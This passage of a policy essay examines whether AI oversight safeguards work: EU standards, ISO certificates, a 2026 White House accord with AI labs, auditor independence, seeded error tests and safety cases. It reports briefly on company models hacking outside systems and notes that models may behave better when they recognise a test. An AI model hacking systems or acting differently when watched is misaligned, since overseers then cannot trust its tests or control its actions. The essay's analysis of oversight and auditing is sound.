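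Those 17 are only potential violations, partly because the question of scope remains, and 32 companies are too few to give a rate for the city. Still, the gap is large, and the Comptroller's staff found it because they examined companies themselves. If they had only confirmed that the department had a review procedure and a file on each company, they might have reported that enforcement was in order. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

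The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to file a short statement. Employers that consider themselves exempt would also have to file, naming their tools and stating how much weight they give them. Failing to file would then be a breach, and an inspector could disprove a false statement. The EU AI Act partly does this by requiring a provider that claims an exemption for a listed system to register it.

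### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act requires effective human oversight but doesn't specify how a provider can prove it. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to each accepted standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

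Presuming that a provider complies with the law if it follows a technical standard helps small companies, which can follow a list of engineering steps instead of paying lawyers to interpret "effectively". It also lets the people who write the standard decide what counts as effective. Suppose the standard on oversight requires an override function, a description of the system's limits and a training plan. A provider with all three would get the presumption even if reviewers using its system caught no errors. If the standard required a measured catch rate, the presumption would favor providers whose reviewers catch errors.

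Most of that content is still unsettled. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. By early December 2026, only the quality-management standard had been published. Publication by the standards bodies does not by itself create the presumption of conformity.

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including benefits and hiring, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking, the label for products that meet EU rules. No outside body checks whether the provider followed a standard. Biometric systems are the main exception, but a provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards can still choose to assess itself. A weak standard could therefore let a provider avoid an outside examination, as well as make that examination easier to pass.

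### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

While they wait for the European standards, many companies cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. An organisation that follows it sets a policy, assesses the risks and effects of its AI, chooses controls, checks its own work and corrects what fails. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the standard resembles a management rule, except that companies adopt it voluntarily. Its annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation can leave some out if it records why.

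An outside certification body audits the organisation, issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, and returns for shorter checks during that time. By issuing the certificate, the body attests that the management system met the standard's requirements at the time of the audit, within the scope printed on the certificate. A software company's certificate might cover its recruitment product but not the product it sells to benefits offices.

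ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation manage AI risks in light of its own objectives. Certification to the standard doesn't show that a particular model is safe or accurate, or that reviewers catch its errors. It also doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which protects people affected by a product. The European standards bodies have written a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

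A buyer can still infer from the certificate that someone at the vendor has had to list its AI systems and that someone from outside has asked questions about them. A careful buyer would worry about a vendor that could not get the certificate.

But a company with a certified quality system can still sell a dangerous product, as European regulators learned from medical devices, which also carry the CE marking. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for use in people. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved the company's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. The authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certification body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business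 records, unless it had evidence of a possible problem. Checking how much approved silicone the company had bought might have exposed the fraud years earlier. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory for medical devices.

### Why form displaces function

Poly Implant Prothèse deceived its auditors, but a structure can fail to constrain an organization even without fraud. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what American employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible structures, such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These signalled respect for the law but left managers largely free to hire and promote as before.

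*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the presence of compliance structures that an employer had not discriminated, even without examining whether the structures worked, so employers in effect helped to write the law that bound them. A regulator who accepts a training certificate and a picture of a reject button as proof of oversight would be making the same inference.

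In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors can seldom inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to produce records that suit them. He thought the likely result was either that a compliance unit would satisfy the auditors while everyone else carried on as before, or that the audit would change the work itself, often for the worse. If a benefits office judges officials by how complete their sign-off records are, they will spend time on the records that they could have spent on the files.

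There is good evidence that some formal structures work, and neither writer shows that such structures are useless. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular staff or a committee responsible for the result did considerably more. An auditor who checked only whether a workplace had a diversity programme would have given the same score to workplaces using either approach.

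### What checklists do well

Surgical checklists have a better record than one might expect from Power's argument. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Its items included confirming the patient's identity and giving antibiotics on time. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

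The Canadian province of Ontario later told its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted it. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance, and the complication rate barely changed. Some surgeons replied that three months was too short to change how teams work. Another plausible reason for the difference is that the eight hospitals had volunteered and trained their staff, whereas some teams in Ontario may have just filled in the form.

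Unlike "ensure effective human oversight", each surgical item names a visible act that people sometimes forget and whose omission can hurt someone. A checklist for AI tests could include the simple connection check that would have exposed Irregular's configuration error. It could also include a line for recording who last approved internet access, and for which model, which might have prompted the UK AI Security Institute to reconsider its open connection sooner.

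Records have value even when nobody reads them at the time. Michigan could recheck its fraud findings because it had kept the files, and Cigna's own records showed how little time its doctors spent on refusals. If a company keeps only the certificate, a later investigator cannot make such checks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the pact as one page long and deliberately light-touch. Trump called it "morally binding", but Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it nonbinding.

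The text, whose own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
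- An internal team makes sure that these controls operate as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies and the administration's AI task force did not agree on dates for the accord until 3 December. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. For each date, the table adds the least a company could do to meet it and what would be evidence that it constrained a model.

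| Deadline | Commitment | The least that would meet it | Evidence of a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A list of names | A release or test that the team stopped or changed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract | Faults that the auditor found and the company fixed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | A web page | Working controls by the dates on it |
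| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | A document | The share of dangerous actions the controls stop |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee | An attempt to arrange one | A decision that went against management |

All five deadlines concern whether something exists or takes place. That is reasonable for the first two months, since nobody can audit a control before it is in place. Stan notes, however, that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also awkward, because the companies hire auditors a month before they must have standards for them to apply. If the auditors' first task is to help write those standards, they will later judge their own work.

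The accord's standard that controls be "operating as intended" is more demanding than its deadlines. At the benefits office, applying it would mean confirming that officials sign each file before the letter goes out. The board would learn little about harm from such a check unless the company had written down an intended result, such as stopping 95% of attempts to reach an outside system. The first layer does contain one such result, which a model plainly fails to meet if it hacks a stranger's website.

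Opinions on the accord differ partly because people compare it with different things. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes outside audits but objects that the text doesn't define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai is right that the text leaves these points undefined, though her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

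The internal team may matter more than the auditor because its members see problems first, but they need the authority to act on them. Basu reports that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team without that authority would not have changed how the executives responded.

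The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to make the board, or a similar body, responsible for assurance that the company manages systemic risks adequately. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how internal auditors could provide this assurance. These auditors might check whether the company's tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and whether its refusal systems work, as well as more familiar matters such as access controls and logs.

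### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had made similar promises before. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a bridge to government action. The accord likewise says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

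In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple, which had signed last, 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

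The indicator closest to the accord's second layer measured whether a company empowered its trust and safety team. A company scored only if it publicly identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, which did not, have all now promised to have a safety team by 31 December.

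Companies earned some of their best marks by doing little or nothing. Eight of the 16 got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or visual models. All 16 passed the indicator for joining a forum that shares information because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but only seven could show that they belonged to a forum that shared information about risks.

A zero on this scale means that the researchers found no public evidence, which is similar to the problem in New York. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the companies had mostly not promised to publish anything, and some have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights. Vague wording also made the scoring harder, and the two initial scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores before the whole group settled them. The study can't show how much of the good behaviour would have happened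 anyway.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them or inform the public. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the first signings, noted that the promises of third-party oversight did not specify who would do the auditing. The 2026 accord improves on this by requiring an auditor and, since December, setting dates. As reported, it still doesn't require a company to publish the auditor's name, terms or findings. If a company announces nothing on 1 January, outsiders may again be unable to tell whether it broke its promise or kept it without saying so.

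### What auditors need to see

To judge whether a safeguard constrains a model, an auditor needs access to much more than documents, and what she needs depends on the claim. If a company says its classifier blocks dangerous requests, she has to be able to send such requests herself, with the classifier on and then off. If it says staff respond to alerts within 30 minutes, she needs the raw alert records, including those from nights and weekends.

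Auditors need more than access to the public product. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs may miss failures that she could find by examining a model's internal workings, retraining it, or reading about how the developer built and tested it. An auditor who sees only released models would also miss dangers that arise in internal tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Auditors also need logs of ordinary use, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

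Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this material from the public, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. That is an argument for giving auditors confidential access and having them publish their conclusions and the limits of what they saw. It doesn't justify withholding the material from them. Even full access won't settle every question. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

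More access can make an auditor more dependent on the company that grants it. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also ask companies to bring in several organisations, let them disagree openly, and help evaluators publish their methods, the access they had and the terms they worked under.

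Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in the forum's longer independence rules. The employment check misses people who recently worked for the company or have a pending job offer from it. The rules also cannot address the prospect of future access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited to test the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one, even if nobody mentions it. Bak-Coleman considers such evaluations captured. A list of loopholes cannot prove that, but no disclosure form would remove the incentive to be lenient.

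Changing who picks and pays the auditor might make audits more reliable. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system. Some plants were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

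Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. AI is harder to measure than smoke, and because few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier model, there might be only a handful of auditors to choose from at random. A government could still hold the money for audits, appoint auditors for fixed terms and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

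## Rules that require proof that a safeguard works

A rule can require an organisation to run seeded tests, or to make a reasoned case that its safeguard works, before relying on it. In a seeded test, the tester plants errors and checks whether the safeguard catches them. This takes much less work than auditing past decisions, because the tester already knows where the errors are. Even an independent auditor may have to reopen thousands of files, as Michigan did, to find out which decisions were wrong.

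### How to run a seeded test

At the benefits office, a test of the officials who sign refusals could work like this:

1. Experienced caseworkers take old applications that they know deserved payment and write a plausible refusal for each, copying mistakes that audits have found.
2. The office mixes these files into the normal workload at random. It adds some unusual refusals that are correct, to measure how often officials overturn good decisions.
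3. Officials work at their usual pace. Software records each decision and blocks the letter for every planted file, whatever the official decides.
4. The office calculates the catch rate and its margin of error.
5. It repeats the test regularly under normal workload, and whenever the software, the staff or the caseload changes.

Suppose the office plants 60 wrong refusals and officials stop 48. The catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 89%. Even if officials stop all 60, the office can't claim that they never miss. The reasoning behind the auditor's sample of 60 signed files gives the highest miss rate, m, that is still plausible after n independent cases without a miss:

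upper bound on m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 60 cases, the office can be 95% confident that its officials miss less than 4.9% of errors like the planted ones.

| Planted errors, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to errors like the planted ones. Catching sixty copies of the same arithmetic slip would show that officials can spot that slip, but not that they can spot an out-of-date wage record.

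### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have run seeded tests for decades. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was a fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American version that stored each screener's responses for the aviation regulator. Under EU rules, a screener who catches too few fakes must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine.

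TIP is also meant to improve screening. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would otherwise never see one. The fake images make threats appear more often, which should help screeners notice them, and also give screeners regular feedback.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fakes appeared on 2.9% of bags. The study measured how the reliability of screeners' scores depends on the number of fakes each screener sees. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck in which images each one saw. About 100 fakes gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to sort screeners roughly. The recommended minimum is 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the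 screener, such as compulsory retraining.

A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the effect of making a test k times as long when its present reliability is r:

new reliability = kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]

Going from 100 fakes to 200 therefore raises reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. The formula fitted the airport's data well. But as scores rose over the four years, screeners became harder to tell apart. In the last six months, a screener needed to see 324 fakes for a reliability of 0.8, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

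If the benefits office planted errors at a similar rate, in about 3% of its 1,000 monthly files, it would have 60 results in two months. But each of its five officials would see only six planted files a month and would need almost 17 months to see 100. The office could therefore find out whether its review step works long before it had enough results to fairly discipline an official for a low score.

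### Seeds that are too easy

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people it had recruited tried to carry real prohibited items through security. TIP scores were a reasonable guide to which screeners did better in these tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fake ones, so TIP overstated how good they were overall.

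Some of the fakes are unconvincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Screeners judged 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

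Screeners may also learn to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in scores came from skill and how much from familiarity, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year. They advise replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90%, and keeping the covert tests. A screener who sees threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat.

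Officials could also recognize planted refusals by an old date or a caseworker's habitual phrasing. The office could check by asking officials to guess which files were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

### Arguing that a whole system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It can therefore cover claims that never reach an official, which a catch rate does not. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* calls safety cases accepted best practice in the UK's safety-critical industries.

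British offshore regulators adopted safety cases after an explosion in 1988 on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. The public inquiry found that complying with detailed rules had not been enough to ensure safety. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, gives the example of the platform's water sprays, which the regulations required to cover the whole production deck. The pumps could lift only a limited amount of water, so full coverage needed fine nozzles, which salt water kept blocking. Inspectors had the blocked nozzles cleared, but others had blocked by the next visit. Only a few areas needed drenching, so an operator who had to argue that the sprays would put out a fire might have chosen fewer, wider nozzles.

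The benefits office might claim that fewer than 1% of the refusals it sends are wrong. The table breaks this into smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What a challenger could ask |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3% of the software's recommended refusals are wrong | Caseworkers decide a random sample afresh | Did they rely on the same out-of-date wage records? |
| Officials stop at least 70% of the wrong ones | Seeded tests under normal workload | Are the planted errors easier than real ones? |
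| No refusal goes out without an official's decision | A test of the software's permissions | How many claims stall as "incomplete" and never get a decision? |

If the first two claims hold, at most 30 of every 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong and at most nine of those get through, which is just under 1%. This calculation leaves out the stalled claims in the third row because they aren't refusals, so the office could meet its 1% target while people entitled to money went without it.

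*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper from March 2026, argues that the debate about safety cases for advanced AI should return to methods that other industries have used for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments consider using safety cases to judge compliance with future rules, but warned that developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review them.

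### Nimrod and the independent challenger

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an independent inquiry for the UK government, examined why the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger.

Haddon-Cave retold the findings in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The defence ministry had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and few there knew that the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, when 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.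 Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". Military safety cases in general started from the assumption that the equipment was safe, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and went unused once written. Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance, much as auditors of AI safeguards often do.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", make them short, and give front-line staff a major role in writing them. Giving staff that role at the benefits office would mean asking the officials who sign refusals what goes wrong.

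Even an honest person writing a safety case tends to look for evidence that supports it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins count this confirmation bias among the credible objections to safety cases. An independent challenger instead assumes that the system is dangerous and tries to find out how. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who warned that organisations often have people who can build a safety case but nobody able to challenge its assumptions.

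Appointing an outsider does not guarantee that anyone will challenge a safety case. The review of the Nimrod safety case held the defence company QinetiQ, its independent adviser, partly responsible for the failure. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, also criticises the ministry's project team for not reading the reports carefully and not properly appointing an independent safety adviser to audit the case. A rule that requires a challenger should therefore let that person interview staff and order new tests, and should require whoever approves the system to answer the challenger's objections in writing. The review also led to an independent regulator for military aviation, according to DE&S, the defence ministry's equipment organisation.

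### What officials have asked for so far

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), comes closest to recommending seeded tests under the AI Act. Its non-binding guide to human oversight describes a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people trust the system too much. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training, then analyses how staff respond. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must notice the error, mark it as wrong and enter the right dose.

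AESIA does not say how many errors to plant or what share people must catch. It also limits the error-planting mode to test environments, because a planted error in a live system could become a real one. That concern is reasonable where insulin is involved, but staff may be more alert in a test session than during a busy workday. Airports keep planted errors from becoming real by removing the fake before the screener clears the bag. Anthropic did this in its study of approval prompts by changing only the text that testers saw.

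In other parts of the guide, AESIA still asks for a safeguard without asking for proof that it works. It generally recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many. It also wants the system to log both the software's proposal and the person's final action. Such a log shows how often people override the software, but not what share of its errors they catch.

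In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to document a sampling method, a sample size, target accuracy rates and an acceptable tolerance, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. Organisations choose their own targets. "Mystery shopping", in which the tester feeds reviewers deliberately misleading information, is optional.

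Financial regulators have taken a different approach. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. Their remarks created no duty to measure anything. In June the FSB began consulting on 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (Investment Week, 2026).

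Holding a senior manager accountable makes blame less likely to fall on someone who had no control, because she can change caseloads, targets and software, while the official who signs refusals cannot. But she might commission a seeded test, or she might just collect signed assurances from her staff. Accountability gives her a reason to choose the test only if she expects someone to measure the result later.

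### Proof before adoption

Green would allow a system to be used only if there is proof that its safeguard works. He proposes replacing the human oversight policies he criticises with a two-stage process of "institutional oversight".

In the first stage, the agency writes a justification for using the algorithm. The agency may not use the algorithm, even with human review, if it violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy. The agency must also present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes the justification and cannot use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

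Today the benefits office can launch its software without knowing how often officials catch its errors, and an applicant has to show that something went wrong. Under Green's proposal, the office could not launch until it knew. It could gather the evidence by having officials decide old applications, some with the software and some without, and by planting errors among the software's recommendations.

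The office would also have to decide what "works" means. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards: people can take over when the AI fails, they detect its errors, or they and the AI together do better than either alone. A justification that met only the first standard would not show that officials catch wrong refusals.

One approval is not enough, because officials may check less carefully once the software has been reliable for a year. Approval could expire unless the office repeats the tests. In a public review, voters who never claim benefits may accept a high rate of wrong refusals. The first stage of Green's proposal partly guards against this, because an algorithm that violates fundamental rights fails there. The proposal covers governments, so insurers and employers would need a separate rule.

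### Penalties when failure is hard to prove

A duty to have working oversight also needs consequences. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models contracts in which a provider promises to pay if its service fails despite the human fallback it advertises. The model covers how large a promised payment courts will enforce, but not regulators' fines. Bauer thinks contracts will supply most of the consequences until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

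Suppose a failure costs a client €10,000, but the client can prove only half of all failures. The provider must promise €20,000 for the client to break even on average. In general, the payment L must satisfy

L ≥ v/θ

where v is the client's loss and θ is the chance of proving the failure. L also can't exceed what the provider is able to pay, or mv, where m is the multiple of the actual loss that courts will enforce. If courts award only the loss itself, m is 1, and no enforceable promise is large enough unless the client can prove every failure.

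Shared errors make failures harder to prove. In the model,

θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ)

where θ₀ is the chance of proof without shared errors, ξ is how far the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it rely on the same underlying model, and κ is the share of AI errors that are common. If θ₀ is 0.5 and ξκ is 0.2, θ falls to 0.4 and the promise must rise to €25,000.

English courts can enforce a payment larger than the loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court might accept the upkeep of human fallback as such an interest, but only where promises already help clients tell providers with real fallback from those without. Because the promises work only if courts enforce them, the market can settle in either of two states. Either courts enforce large promises and clients can rely on them, or courts award only compensation and clients learn nothing from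 the promises. In Bauer's calibration for England, the tipping point is a multiple of 1.77. If insurers withdrew cover for long enough, the market could fall below that point and stay there after cover returned.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Bauer took the model's values from legal sources and an earlier paper rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has accepted this interest. Software has verified the core of the mathematics, but not whether courts behave as the model assumes, which it can't check. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concedes that the parties could make oversight a main duty in the contract, so the trap costs them at most the expense of drafting those terms.

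The first inequality is useful without the rest of the model. If regular seeded tests raised the chance of proving a failure from 50% to 80%, a promise of €12,500 would be enough. Similar arithmetic applies to fines, since a small fine for a breach that regulators rarely detect gives a company little reason to comply.

### Objections to requiring proof

Proving that a safeguard works costs money. If each planted file takes 45 minutes to prepare, the benefits office spends about 22 hours a month preparing 30. Its officials spend about 83 hours reading 1,000 files at five minutes each, so the test adds roughly a quarter to the review time. That is a lot for a routine check, but it is easier to justify if the test shows that the review achieves almost nothing. Offices that use the same software could share planted files, provided they replace them before staff recognise them. Safety cases can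 cost far more, and the Nimrod case shows that an expensive one can still be poor.

A small firm that makes 20 AI-assisted decisions a month and plants errors in 3% of them would need more than eight years to collect 60 results. It could instead test staff on 60 files in one five-hour session, which would be less realistic but much better than no test. Providers could also combine results from many customers, but the average could hide one customer whose staff approve everything, as pooled figures can under New York City's hiring law. One fair way to divide the work would be for the provider to prove that trained people can catch errors using its software, and for each small customer to run a short test to show that its own staff are not far worse.

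Testers can plant examples of known dangers that seldom occur, but some harms are too rare or too unfamiliar to test this way. Showing that a safeguard fails less than once in a billion cases would take about three billion planted cases without a miss, and nobody can plant a danger that nobody has imagined. A regulator who insisted on a failure rate for such harms would probably get an invented one. A safety case for these harms has to rely more on facts about the design that a challenger can check, such as whether an AI agent has any route to the payment system.

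A required catch rate also gives managers a reason to rig the test. If the office had to stop using its software whenever officials caught fewer than 80% of planted errors, managers could plant easy ones or warn staff that a test was coming. Someone outside the office should write the planted files and decide when they appear. The office should also have caseworkers recheck a random sample of real decisions, as airports use covert tests alongside TIP. If officials catch more planted errors but as many wrong refusals as before reach applicants, the officials have probably learned to recognize the planted files.
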